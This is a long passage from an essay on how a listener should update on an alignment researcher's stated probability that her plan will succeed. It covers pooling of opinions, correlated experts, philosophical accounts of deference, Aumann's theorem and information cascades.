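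Averaging can also produce an opinion that the combined evidence contradicts. In *Updating on the evidence of others*, Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two friends who each toss the same coin 20 times in private to learn how biased it is. One gets 5 heads and thinks the coin probably lands heads about a quarter of the time, while the other gets 15 and thinks it's probably about three quarters. If they average their credences, both will think the coin is probably strongly biased one way or the other. But between them they have seen 20 heads in 40 tosses, so the coin is probably close to fair. If they initially considered every possible bias equally likely, multiplying their credences in each bias gives exactly the opinion that all 40 tosses support.

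Averaging log-odds makes more sense when two people have looked at the same evidence. In the running example, this is the same as starting at the shared odds of 1/9 and counting each person's evidence at half strength. The listener's factor of 2.25 becomes 1.5 and the researcher's 9 becomes 3, which gives odds of 1/2. If they had both found a factor of 9, the result would be 50%, as if only one of them had studied the plan. That is correct if they read the same papers and came to the same conclusion, but it counts only half of their evidence if they worked separately. Dietrich and List (2014) likewise conclude in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the choice between this kind of averaging and multiplication depends on whether people's opinions come from shared or private information.

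### Five researchers with one teacher

Shared evidence matters more as the number of researchers grows. Suppose five researchers each started at 10% and now say 50%, and the listener is again at 20% from independent study. If all five worked separately, he should multiply his odds by 9 five times, a factor of 59,049, which raises his probability to 99.99%.

Now suppose all five learned about the plan from the same teacher and simply believe what the teacher told them. Their five statements count as one piece of evidence, with a factor of 9, so the listener should end at 69%. Asking five more of the teacher's students would not change this.

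Real students usually add something of their own. Suppose the teacher's arguments account for a factor of 6 and each student's own work for a factor of 1.5, so that each student still reaches 50%. The combined factor is 6 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 46, which brings the listener to 92%. Two researchers who had worked entirely separately would have brought him to 95%.

Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving less weight to people whose opinions depend on one another. If a listener thinks that five people are worth three independent ones, he can give each a weight of 3/5. But he has to judge the overlap himself, and a bad guess can lead to a large error. Treating these five students as worth three would give him a probability of 99.5% instead of the correct 92%, making the chance of failure about a fifteenth of what it should be. Easwaran and colleagues say it is still an open question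 whether any simple formula can handle such correlations in general.

People who formed their opinions separately can create the same problem by talking to each other. In one example, two people each give a claim 60%, compare notes and both move to 69%. A third person, who gives it 80%, then multiplies their own odds by the odds from both new figures and reaches 95%. But each 69% already includes both opinions, so the third person has counted them twice. Counting each opinion once gives the correct answer, 90%. A listener can avoid this mistake by asking each researcher for an independent impression.

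Even if the five researchers worked separately, a 99.99% chance of success is implausible for any research plan. This is partly because researchers mostly have evidence about whether a technique is sound, while success also depends on events that nobody can predict well, such as when transformative AI arrives.

Easwaran and colleagues discuss a similar case with coins. Two people know that a coin is either fair or lands heads two thirds of the time, and each gives heads on the next toss a 60% chance. They should combine their opinions about whether the coin is biased and work out the chance of heads from that, which gives 63%. Multiplying their odds of heads would give 69%, which is too high because even the biased coin lands heads only two thirds of the time.

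The listener can do the same with the plan. Suppose a sound technique has a 60% chance of being ready in time, an unsound one has no chance, and nobody has further evidence about the timing. The shared 10% then implies a one in six chance that the technique is sound. The listener's 20% implies one in three, and the researcher's 50% implies five in six. Combining their evidence about soundness gives odds of 12.5 to 1, or 93%, and 60% of that is 56%. So the listener should end at 56% instead of 69%, even though his evidence about the technique is independent of the researcher's. His probability could not exceed 60% however many researchers he consulted.

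### Trusting an expert too much

The standard treatment regards the researcher as a measuring instrument and leaves out her motives. Valsecchi contrasts it with work in game theory, where experts choose their words with a purpose. In one model by Ottaviani and Sørensen, an expert mainly wants to look competent once the truth comes out. If the listener understands this, the expert can communicate at most two different messages, one favourable and one unfavourable, so the listener learns which way the expert's evidence points but not how strong it is. If a researcher's situation is like this, 50% and 80% may have the same likelihood ratio, because both convey the same favourable message.

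An expert can also mislead without trying, by being less reliable than the listener assumes. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, study this with a standard model in which a learner repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The learner can see what an expert wins, but not which machine the expert is playing. It assumes that the expert always plays the best machine, and rules out any theory about the payouts that doesn't fit the expert's winnings.

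If the expert makes occasional mistakes, the learner still finds the best machine eventually, but takes longer. But if someone deliberately mixes in misleading outcomes, and their share passes a certain threshold, the learner settles on a false theory and keeps losing money at a steady rate. The paper describes the learner as "confidently wrong". More data doesn't help, because the learner interprets every new outcome assuming the expert is reliable.

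An expert who always plays perfectly may also be useless to the learner. One set of simulations had 500 possible arrangements of the machines, and the best machine paid out in the same way in all of them, so the expert's winnings gave no information about which machine it was. Learners that relied only on the expert made no progress. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested a learner that estimated at each step whether it would learn more from the expert or from its own play, and it consistently ignored the expert. In other simulations, where the expert's winnings were informative, choosing between the two sources this way made learning roughly 10% faster than always using the same one.

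They handle unreliable experts by having the learner treat the expert's reliability as another unknown and update its beliefs about the expert and the machines together. This assumes that the expert can't invent winnings, whereas a researcher can state any probability she likes. The learner also gets thousands of outcomes from its own play, while a listener will see the plan succeed or fail only once, too late for revising his opinion of the researcher to help.

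A listener can still apply the idea to a single number. Suppose he thinks the researcher is equally likely to be the calibrated expert described earlier, who says 50% about 45% of plans that will work and 5% of plans that will fail, or an enthusiast who says 50% about every plan. Averaging over the two, the probability that she says 50% is 72.5% if the plan will work and 52.5% if it will fail. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.4, so the listener's probability that the plan will work rises from 20% to 26%.

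Her answer of 50% is also evidence about the researcher herself. An enthusiast was certain to say it, while a calibrated expert would have said it only 13% of the time, given his own view of the plan. His credence that she is calibrated therefore falls from 50% to about 12%. This leaves his probability that the plan will succeed well below the midpoint between the 20% he would hold if she were an enthusiast and the 69% he would hold if she were calibrated. If he then discovered that she had once given another of her own plans a 5% chance, he would know that she isn't an enthusiast of this kind, and he would raise his probability to 69%.

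## When should a listener adopt the expert's probability outright?

Some philosophers recommend that laypeople simply adopt the opinions of experts, whatever those opinions are. Applied to an alignment plan, the argument for doing so goes like this:

1. The researcher has more evidence about the plan than the listener, and more practice in judging such evidence.
2. Much of what she knows is tacit. It shapes her credence, but she can't write it down for him to check.
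3. The listener is a beginner, so his own assessment of the plan adds mostly error.
4. His credence will therefore be more accurate, on average, if he replaces it with hers.

Listeners may do better to leave out their own assessment entirely, even if a poor assessment deserves a little weight. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the philosophical debate, gives the usual reason. An ideal thinker could give their own view exactly the small weight it deserves, but real people overrate their own judgment.

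When a researcher's estimate is much more accurate than a listener's, the listener can gain little by averaging in his own and lose much more by giving it too much weight. Suppose the researcher's estimate is typically 10 percentage points away from the probability that all the available evidence would support, and the listener's is typically 30 points away. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated and that neither leans toward optimism or pessimism. The best weighted average gives the listener's estimate a tenth of the weight and reduces the typical error only from 10 points to 9.5. Equal weights raise it to about 16 points. If the listener's estimate gets more than a fifth of the weight, the average is less accurate than the researcher's estimate alone.

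But suppose the researcher also overrates her own plans by 20 points on average. Her typical error is then about 22 points, and averaging her probability equally with the listener's reduces the error to about 19, even though the listener is a beginner. So the argument for adopting her probability outright works only if her errors are mostly random.

### Do the premises hold for alignment plans?

The safest assumption is that the researcher has more evidence than the listener. Someone who has worked on a plan for years knows which approaches failed and what colleagues say about it in private. It is less clear that she has more relevant practice. She has practised proving theorems or training models, but nobody has had much practice at predicting whether an alignment plan will meet its deadline. Success also depends on matters outside her field, such as whether developers will pay for the technique,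 and a listener who has worked for a developer may know more about that.

Tacit knowledge plays a part in alignment, as in Wentworth's gut feeling about his timeline. A chess master may also struggle to explain why a position is lost, but that judgment comes from thousands of games with clear results. Alignment researchers haven't had that kind of feedback on whether their plans work. If a researcher can't explain her reasons and has no record of outcomes, a listener can't tell whether her confidence reflects knowledge or hope.

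On technical questions, a beginner's assessment probably adds mostly error. Worsnip gives the example of laypeople who try to work out from raw climate data whether humans are warming the planet. They lack the training to interpret the data, so even those who reach the right answer have gone about it the wrong way. A reader who finds a theory of agency "too vague" after one evening may be in the same position. But the same reader may have started at 10% because most ambitious research programmes fall short of their goals, which he can judge without knowing anything about agency. He should discard that figure only if he thinks the researcher has already allowed for how often such programmes fall short.

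The premises are therefore most convincing for one part of the question, whether the technique works. The listener could adopt the researcher's 50% for that part alone. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that everything else goes right once the technique works, his probability for the whole plan is 15%. This kind of limited deference is normal. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, observe that people defer to the pollster Nate Silver about who will win an election, but not about the weather.

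### What full deference requires

Philosophers usually define full deference with a rule from Haim Gaifman's work in 1988. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, states it for a single claim: given that the expert's probability for the claim is some number, your credence should be that number. In symbols,

C(q | P(q) = x) = x

where C is the listener's credence, P(q) is the expert's probability for the claim q, and the vertical bar means "given that". Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, from 1984, applies the same rule to one's own future opinions. Someone who knew that they would give rain a 25% chance tomorrow should give it 25% today.

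A listener who follows Gaifman's rule must regard the researcher as calibrated at every number she might give, even after taking account of everything he knows. This is a lot to believe about anyone. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) says he would believe a weather forecaster who was confident of snow, but would conclude that she was crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants. He thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, partly for this reason and partly because nobody can be certain of their own ability to pick good advisers. A reader who would adopt Wentworth's probability if it were 50% but not if it were 99.9% is not fully deferring to him, because the reader is using their own sense of what is plausible to decide which numbers to accept.

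Elga also points out that deferring to a forecaster usually means trusting two things at once, her information and her judgment. A drunk forecaster may have all the data and draw the wrong conclusions from it. A sober one may reason perfectly but not know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. In the second case you shouldn't adopt her 5% chance of rain, but you can still defer to her judgment by adopting the probability she would give if you told her about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom you treat this way a guru, and writes the rule as

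C(q | the expert's probabilities are P) = P(q | X)

where X is whatever you know and she doesn't.

A listener who has information the researcher lacks can ask her for a probability that takes it into account. Suppose she gives the plan a 50% chance of success, assuming transformative AI is ten years away, but an official knows of an unannounced government programme that will probably bring it within three. He can ask her how likely the plan would be to succeed if only three years were left. If she says 15% and he trusts her judgment, he should adopt that figure.

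An alignment researcher may have more information than a listener, or better judgment. Her advantage in information is easier to believe in, but she can share much of it. A listener who has read everything she has written, and talked to her about the rest, needs her probability only if she is also better at drawing conclusions from the same facts. There is less reason to be confident that she is. Someone who has staked a career on a plan may be a little like the drunk forecaster, who has excellent information but doesn't respond to it properly.

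### When two experts disagree

The argument for deference applies equally to researchers who disagree with each other. Christiano, for example, was far more hopeful about solving alignment on paper in advance than he thought people at MIRI were. Both sides have years of experience and tacit knowledge that a beginner lacks, so the argument implies that the beginner should adopt both of their conflicting probabilities.

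Unless a listener is certain that two researchers will agree, he cannot consistently plan to adopt either one's probability if he hears only that one, and to average the two if he hears both. Gallow proves this in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*. Suppose each researcher will say either 20% or 60%, and the listener plans to believe 20% if both say 20%, and 40% if they differ. He hears the first say 20%, and thinks there is a one in four chance that the second will say 60%. Deferring to the first researcher would require him to believe 20%, but his credence should already be 25%, because he has a three in four chance of ending at 20% and a one in four chance of ending at 40%.

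Adjusting the weights in the average doesn't solve the problem in general. Gallow suggests that the listener may have to either stop deferring to each expert individually or rank one above the other and follow that one whenever they disagree. A reader who knows that informed pessimists exist therefore has a reason not to adopt an optimist's number outright, even before learning the pessimists' numbers.

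### Experts who doubt themselves

Full deference runs into another problem when the expert is modest, which in this debate means that she isn't certain her own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. Suppose a listener wants to defer on every question to whichever of two researchers, Ruth and Sam, is the better judge. Ruth is the better judge, but she is only 70% confident of that. If the listener learns that Ruth is the better judge, full deference requires him to adopt all her opinions, including her 70% confidence that she is the better judge. But he has just learned that she is, so he must be 100% sure of it. As Dorst and colleagues explain, no consistent person can fully defer on every question to an expert who might be modest.

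One repair is to adopt the opinions Ruth would have if she learned that she was the better judge. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. Suppose Ruth is 80% sure that Sam is the better judge, and Sam is 80% sure that Ruth is. Each would become certain of the truth if told it, so a listener can follow the repaired rule. Yet whichever of them is the better judge thinks the other probably is. If the listener let that person bet for him on this question, he would lose every time, and he would do better relying on his own probability of 50%.

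Their own proposal starts from decisions. To defer to an expert, in their sense, is to prefer that she make any decision for you, using her probabilities and your goals, instead of making it with your present probabilities. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney, and prove that it is equivalent to a condition they call total trust:

E_C(X | E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

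Here E_C is the listener's estimate of a quantity and E_P is the expert's. In words, if the listener learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, his own estimate should become at least t. For a single claim, if he learns that her probability is at least 70%, his should become at least 70%. Likewise, if he learns that her probability is at most 30%, his should become at most 30%.

Total trust allows the better judge to be modest, meaning unsure of being the better judge, because it doesn't require the listener to match the judge's probability exactly. If the listener learns that the better judge gives at least 70% to Ruth being the better judge, he can give it 100% without violating total trust.

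Dorst and colleagues also show that a listener totally trusts an expert about some quantity exactly when he expects her estimate to be at least as accurate as his own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if people always expect to score best by reporting what they really think. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari, 2023) gives a simpler proof of the corresponding result for all of an expert's estimates taken together.

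Greater accuracy justifies total trust, but a listener can totally trust someone without adopting her probabilities. So the argument at the start of this section does not show that a listener should adopt the researcher's probability just because she is more accurate.

Suppose, for example, that the listener expects a researcher's verdicts on 100 plans to turn out as follows.

| Her probability | Number of plans | Plans that succeed | Success rate |
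|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 10% | 70 | 2 | 3% |

Twenty of the 100 plans succeed, so the listener gives any one of them 20% before hearing from the expert. If he learns only that she has given a plan at least 50%, he should go to 60%, because 18 of the 30 plans she rates that highly succeed. If he learns only that her probability reaches some other threshold, his should reach it too, so he totally trusts her about whether a plan will succeed. But if he learns that she gave a plan exactly 50%, he should go to 40%.

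The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The listener scores 0.160 by always saying 20%. The researcher scores 0.074, which makes her a much better forecaster. He can still improve on her numbers by replacing each with the success rate in the table, which brings his score to 0.067.

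The same pattern appears in decisions. Suppose a funder gains 55 units for each plan that succeeds and loses 45 for each that fails, so a grant is worth making when the probability of success is above 45%. If he relies on his own 20%, he funds nothing and gains nothing. If he adopts her probabilities, he funds 30 plans and gains 450. If he treats her 50% as 40%, he funds only ten plans, all of which succeed, and gains 550.

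*Local Trust*, an essay based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, has a similar example in which a forecaster says 75% and the listener moves to 70%. The listener can trust her without adopting her probability because the listener is deferring to her on one subject only, and may know something about her as a forecaster that she doesn't. This can happen even if she is entirely certain of her own expertise.

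The listener in these examples knows how to correct the expert's numbers. Someone reading an alignment researcher's post has to guess at the correction, and a bad guess could leave them with a less accurate probability than if they had adopted the researcher's outright.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Some philosophers think the listener should not make such corrections. Linda Zagzebski, whose 2012 account Worsnip describes, holds that an authority's belief replaces the listener's own reasons. She takes the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who called a reason that replaces others preemptive. Suppose a reader thinks the vagueness of a plan's steps counts against it, then learns that an authority on such plans expects it to succeed. On Zagzebski's view, the reader should stop giving any weight to the vagueness.

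There is a good case for adopting the researcher's probability outright. She presumably knew that the steps were vague when she arrived at 50%, so a listener who lowers her number for vagueness may be counting the same fact twice. People also tend to lower the number too much, and the earlier calculation showed how harmful that can be.

Jennifer Lackey, who thinks of experts as advisers, objects that an expert sometimes says something obviously absurd, and a listener whose own reasons no longer count has no way to recognise the absurdity. Zagzebski's defenders could reply that saying absurd things shows that a person isn't an authority. But the listener can recognise a claim as absurd only by weighing his own reasons for thinking it false, which the expert's word was supposed to replace.

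Worsnip thinks Lackey's objection is stronger against deferring to one expert than against deferring to a consensus. Scientific truths can be very counterintuitive, so if nearly all genuine experts accept a claim that seems absurd, a layperson may still have to believe it. A researcher's probability for her own plan is one person's opinion, often about a plan that other specialists doubt.

The opposing view, that the listener should weigh the expert's opinion alongside his other reasons, also has a weakness, because he may be unable to evaluate some of those reasons. Worsnip replies that people aren't irrational if they draw no conclusions from evidence they are incompetent to evaluate. A funder who understands the industry could therefore leave out his impression of the mathematics and still count the plan's failure to address competitive pressure. For alignment plans, this seems better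 than adopting the expert's probability outright, because it prevents the most likely mistakes and still lets him notice when her probability is absurd.

Michael Huemer, another philosopher whom Worsnip discusses, recommends that laypeople suspend judgment when experts disagree widely. If specialists haven't settled a question, an outsider thinking alone is even less likely to. This is good advice for a reader who is merely curious, but a funder can't follow it completely, because refusing a grant is also a decision, and it makes sense only if the chance of success is low enough. Huemer's argument still gives the funder a reason not to be very confident in either direction.

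### How much should anyone trust their own view?

Rice notes that deferring to a single expert can be quite immodest, because a person who is modest about their own opinions tries to average the views of many people, perhaps giving more weight to experts. If ten equally well-informed people have considered a plan, and one gives it a 50% chance of success while the other nine give it 10%, their average is 14%, and a reader who adopts the 50% is siding with one of them against the other nine.

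Lewis defends a strong form of modesty. He thinks that on most questions people should give hardly any weight to the view they find most convincing and follow what an idealised consensus of experts would say. For an alignment plan, the listener would have to imagine that consensus, because the field doesn't have one.

One argument for modesty concerns epistemic peers, people who regard each other as equally good judges. Suppose two such researchers disagree about ten plans, none of which has finished. If each favors their own verdicts enough to think they have a 70% chance of being right in each dispute, each will expect to be right about roughly seven of the ten. Each can then claim to be the better judge, although they have no results to support this. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that peers should give each other's opinions equal weight.

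Elga acknowledges that giving peers' opinions equal weight seems to have unattractive consequences. A person with 99 peers would give their own careful study of a question one hundredth of the total weight, and might as well poll the others instead. On controversial questions, they might have to give up nearly every firm opinion. Elga argues that his view doesn't lead people to suspend judgment so widely.

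Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thinks a group of experts deserves more trust when its members stand to gain more by being right. Share prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by trading on it. The officials who set Japan's monetary policy had no comparable incentive, and Yudkowsky thought it reasonable to side with the economists who criticised them.

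By that standard, a researcher's stated probability deserves little automatic deference, since nobody earns anything by correcting it and its author loses little if it is wrong. But the reader's own 10% has the same problem. Defenders of modesty can also reply that people who wrongly reject expert opinion usually have a story about why the experts' incentives are bad, and that readers would have to assess such a story with the same judgment that is in doubt.

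The economist Philip Trammell offers a more limited reason to trust one's own group. He writes about the effective altruism community, but his argument applies equally well to people who follow alignment research. An insider may know how the group came to hold an unusual opinion. If its members started with ordinary views and changed them after doing research, the insider should move toward the group's opinion. If they held the unusual opinion from the beginning, the insider should move toward what other people think.

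He illustrates this with a population in which half the people are sceptics, who initially give a claim a 1/3 chance, and half are enthusiasts, who initially give it a 1/2 chance. One of them does research that has a 10% chance of justifying an increase of 1/6, a 10% chance of justifying a decrease of 1/6, and an 80% chance of showing nothing. Afterwards she gives the claim a 1/2 chance. An outsider can't tell whether she is a sceptic who found support or an enthusiast who found nothing, but the second is eight times as likely. The outsider should therefore raise their credence by only a ninth of 1/6, or about 2 percentage points. An insider who knows she began as a sceptic should raise theirs by the full 1/6, or about 17 points, and one who knows she began as an enthusiast shouldn't change theirs at all.

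A reader who has followed a researcher for years, and has seen her start out doubtful and become more confident as results came in, may therefore be justified in giving her 50% estimate more weight than a newcomer would. Trammell warns that people should be somewhat suspicious of themselves if they find reasons like this for most of their group's unusual opinions.

He also thinks people are too quick to dismiss critics for knowing less. Yudkowsky is far more worried than Mark Zuckerberg that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and has studied the question for much longer. That is a reason to take his view seriously. But Zuckerberg can see this too and still isn't persuaded, which is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Similarly, if a researcher's colleagues know how confident she is in her plan and still doubt it, their doubt is some evidence against the plan, even if they have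 never studied it in detail.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Trammell's point about critics rests on a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. By this theorem, two people must assign the same probability to a claim if they had the same probabilities before they saw any evidence, both update by Bayes' theorem, and their current probabilities for the claim are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The two numbers must be equal even if the people have seen different evidence and never share it.

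Surprisingly, the theorem holds even when two reasonable people start with different evidence, because each can infer something about the other's evidence from the other's probability. If the researcher hears the listener's 20% and still says 50%, the listener learns that her evidence is strong enough that his didn't change her mind, and he has to take that into account. As long as their probabilities differ, at least one of them has a reason to change theirs.

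Where Aumann's theorem applies, the listener and the researcher must end up with the same probability, but it need not be the one the researcher started with. In the earlier example with independent evidence, the listener starts at 20% and the researcher at 50%, and both end at 69% once they combine what they know.

The theorem's assumptions don't hold for someone reading a post about an alignment plan. The reader and the researcher may have started with very different ideas of how hard alignment is. The reader may suspect the researcher of wishful thinking, and the researcher may doubt that a beginner can interpret the evidence properly. The researcher also doesn't know the reader's probability, so she can't respond to it.

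Researchers who have argued with each other for years come closer to meeting the conditions, because each knows roughly what the other thinks. If they still disagree, different evidence can't fully explain it. They must also differ in their starting assumptions or reasoning, or at least suspect that they do. A listener choosing between them therefore has to judge whose assumptions are more plausible as well as who knows more facts, and he can't judge the assumptions by adopting either researcher's number.

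## Why build a model of one's own?

A listener can judge whose assumptions are more plausible only if he has his own account of why the plan would work or fail. Building one takes much longer than reading the researcher's probability, but one argument for doing so is that a listener who understands her reasons well enough no longer needs her opinion.

### When reasons make an opinion redundant

People in the field sometimes say that argument screens off authority. They mean that once you know all the reasons for a claim, learning who believes it should not change your credence any further. In symbols,

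P(plan works | reasons, opinion) = P(plan works | reasons)

If a researcher's opinion is connected to whether the plan will work only through the reasons she has found, someone who already knows those reasons learns nothing more about the plan's chances from her opinion. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

Suppose a researcher's opinion of a plan depends on a single experiment, which succeeds for 80% of plans that will work and 20% of plans that won't. She occasionally misreads the data, so she calls a plan promising 90% of the time after a success and 10% of the time after a failure. Before hearing her opinion, the listener thinks the plan has a 20% chance of working.

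| What the listener learns | His new credence |
|---|---|
| She calls the plan promising | 42% |
| The experiment succeeded | 50% |
| The experiment succeeded, and she calls the plan promising | 50% |
| The experiment failed, and she calls the plan promising | 6% |

Once he knows that the experiment succeeded, her praise adds nothing, because she had a 90% chance of giving it whether or not the plan will work. But if he hears her praise first, the result of the experiment still changes his probability from 42% to either 50% or 6%.

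Real listeners rarely know all of an expert's reasons. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI built with modern methods would kill everyone. In his essay about the book, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, MIRI alignment researcher Max Harms writes that their pessimism, like his own, comes from years of looking hard for solutions and finding none. A short book for the public can mention that search but can't take readers through every failed attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence is therefore still some evidence even to a reader who has understood every argument in the book.

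An expert is also more likely than a novice to have heard of any good objection to an argument, so if both offer the same argument, the expert's endorsement makes it less likely that a fatal objection exists. Her sense of how strong each step is may rest partly on knowledge she can't put into words.

The listener may also misjudge the reasons he has. Suppose he looks at the experiment's data himself but gets the result wrong 30% of the time. If he thinks the experiment succeeded, that alone should move him from 20% to only 29%. If he then hears that the researcher calls the plan promising, he should go to 46%. Her opinion should now move him more than his own reading of the data, because she reads data better than he does.

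### Accuracy is a weak reason for beginners

Newcomers to AI safety often hear that they should form their own view of the problem instead of relying on senior people. Doing so probably won't make them right more often, though they may take the advice to mean that it will. A beginner can easily find several people who are more able and have thought about the question for longer. The average of their opinions will probably be more accurate than a model he built in a few months, as defenders of epistemic modesty would expect.

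A researcher has better reasons to build her own model. Many people find it hard to spend years on work they believe in only because someone else does. A model also makes her better at the work. She decides every day which odd result to pursue and which experiment to drop, and knowing that the plan has a 50% chance of success doesn't help her choose.

Suppose ten good researchers favour ten incompatible approaches, and a newcomer gives each approach a 10% chance of being right. If he divides his time equally among the ten, he will probably contribute little to any of them. He would do better to pick one, learn to see the problem as its author does, and use that view to make his daily decisions. He can do this while still believing that the approach is 90% likely to be wrong. Doing good work within an approach doesn't prove that the approach reduces the risk from AI.

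A person's model can also help others even when it is less accurate than the experts', because someone who works through the argument independently makes different mistakes and may notice a gap that everyone else missed.

### What a number leaves out

A listener who knows only that a researcher gives her plan a 50% chance of success doesn't know what would change her mind. Suppose her plan is to build an instrument that reads an AI system's concepts directly. Nearly all her doubt is about whether AI systems trained in very different ways end up with much the same concepts, so that an instrument built for one will work on the next. She gives the plan an 80% chance if they do and a 5% chance if they don't. She is 60% confident that they do, so her overall figure is 50%.

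The listener agrees with her about the 80% and the 5%, but is only 20% confident in the assumption, so he gives the plan a 20% chance of success. They therefore disagree only about whether different systems share concepts, which neither could have learned from comparing their estimates of 50% and 20% for the plan.

They can also agree in advance on what a test would show. For example, they might agree that a comparison of two very different systems has a 90% chance of finding matching concepts if the assumption is true, and a 30% chance if it's false.

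| | Researcher | Listener |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the assumption | 60% | 20% |
| Credence in the plan before the test | 50% | 20% |
| After a match | 66% | 37% |
| After a mismatch | 18% | 8% |

A second listener, who had adopted the researcher's 50%, wouldn't know how to change it when the result came out. He might not even realise that the result had anything to do with the plan. He would have to ask her for a new number, and until she replied he would be relying on one she might have abandoned.

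The model also helps a funder decide what to do next. A funder who knew only the 50% might pay for the whole plan, but one who also knew about the assumption would pay for the comparison first and avoid most of the cost if the concepts didn't match.

Now suppose that transformative AI seems likely to arrive in five years instead of ten. The researcher thinks the instrument is much less likely to be finished by then, even if her assumption is true, so she lowers the 80% to 30% and the 5% to almost nothing. Her probability for the plan falls from 50% to 18%. Another plan at 50% might use a technique that already exists, so that the only doubt is whether developers will adopt it. An earlier deadline might hardly affect that plan, so the two plans would need very different updates even though they have the same probability today.

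A model also shows which plans would fail together. If a funder supports two plans that both depend on the shared-concepts assumption, and the researcher's figures apply to each, the chance that both fail is about 39%. For two unrelated plans, each with a 50% chance of success, it would be 25%.

Harms's essay includes a real case of people using a model to find where they disagree. He was replying to Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who had reviewed the book and put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%. The blogger reached that figure by multiplying five estimates, including a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent AI and a 70% chance that ordinary training will make it safe enough. Harms could therefore question each step, and he learned by asking that the 10% covered the possibility of a worldwide ban, which is what the pessimists recommend.

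Harms also objected that developers might not build superintelligence with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI on people's ratings of its answers. Another reader suggested that the blogger had used the method's name as shorthand for current alignment techniques. Harms confirmed this with the blogger and added a correction to the essay. If the blogger had published only the 2.6%, nobody could have found either misunderstanding.

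### How a group can copy an early mistake

The case for independent models is stronger for a group than for a single listener, because people who defer to one another can end up relying on very little evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explain in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* how this can happen even if everyone is rational. They give the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper. The referee can't judge the paper's quality perfectly, so the earlier rejection is a reason to reject it again. A third referee who hears of both rejections has an even stronger reason. The same could happen to a grant application for an alignment plan.

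Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to join a plan. At first they all think the plan is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each then studies it in private and forms a favourable or unfavourable impression, which has a 70% chance of being right. They can see earlier researchers' decisions but not their impressions. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calls the first three people to decide Ann, Bob and Carol.

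Ann has only her own impression, which is favourable, so she joins. Bob can infer from her joining that her impression was favourable. If his is too, he joins. If his is unfavourable, the two impressions cancel out, leaving him at 50%, and he decides by tossing a coin.

Suppose Bob joins. Carol knows that Ann's impression was favourable and that Bob's probably was too, although he may have joined on a coin toss. From their decisions alone, she should give the plan a 75% chance of being sound. If her own impression is unfavourable, she should lower that to 57%, which is still more than half, so she joins anyway.

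Carol would have joined whatever she thought, so her decision gives Dan, who comes next, no information about her impression. He is in the same position as she was, so he also joins, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people act in the same way whatever their private impressions are. An outsider who sees that a hundred researchers have joined should still put the probability that the plan is sound at 75%, rather than near certainty, because only the first two decisions contained any information.

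If Ann and Bob had both stayed away, everyone else would have stayed away too, and for equally good reasons. In this model, the group eventually settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time. If a hundred people pooled all their impressions, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

Matters can get worse when a respected person goes first. Suppose Ann's impressions are right 71% of the time, and everyone else's 70%. Bob and everyone after him should then follow Ann, even if their own impressions differ from hers. The group is right only 71% of the time, instead of 75%, because it relies entirely on Ann. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy in their 2021 survey. According to the Talmud, judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior judges couldn't follow the senior ones. Alignment researchers could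 also ask junior colleagues for their estimates first.

Someone who trusts their own judgment slightly too much can help the group. If Bob always follows his own impression when it conflicts with Ann's, instead of tossing a coin, Carol learns exactly what he thought. The group is then right about 81% of the time. Bob is no less accurate on average, because when the impressions conflict he has a 50% chance of being right either way.

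Cascades are also easy to break. Suppose a hundred people have joined the plan and someone then publishes one unfavourable result that is as reliable as a single private impression. The next person should give the plan a 57% chance of success. If their own impression was also unfavourable, they would lower that to 36% and stay away, despite the hundred who had joined.

The problem arises because a decision to join or stay away reveals so little. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in the survey that cascades usually don't occur when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, because even a small change in someone's belief then changes what they do. Probabilities offer a nearly continuous range. Suppose each person takes account of everyone before them, then publishes their credence, rounded to the nearest 10%. Ann says 70%. Bob says 80% if his own impression agrees with hers and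 50% if it doesn't, so Carol can work out his impression. If each person's impression is again right 70% of the time, the group settles on the wrong answer only about 1.4% of the time.

This is a good argument for researchers publishing probabilities instead of just calling a plan promising. But each listener has to know who had heard from whom, or Carol would count Ann's evidence twice.

Alignment researchers don't queue up like this, and many explain their reasons at length. But outsiders can often see who joined or funded a project without seeing those people's doubts. Newcomers may also choose whom to trust by looking at whom others already trust. A plan can then attract money and talent mainly because it has attracted them before, which makes hype possible. And if most people are going to defer anyway, they have little reason to look for new evidence.

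### Does it help to communicate less?

If people mislead one another, perhaps they should talk less. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman imagines four medical researchers who can use an established treatment or a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

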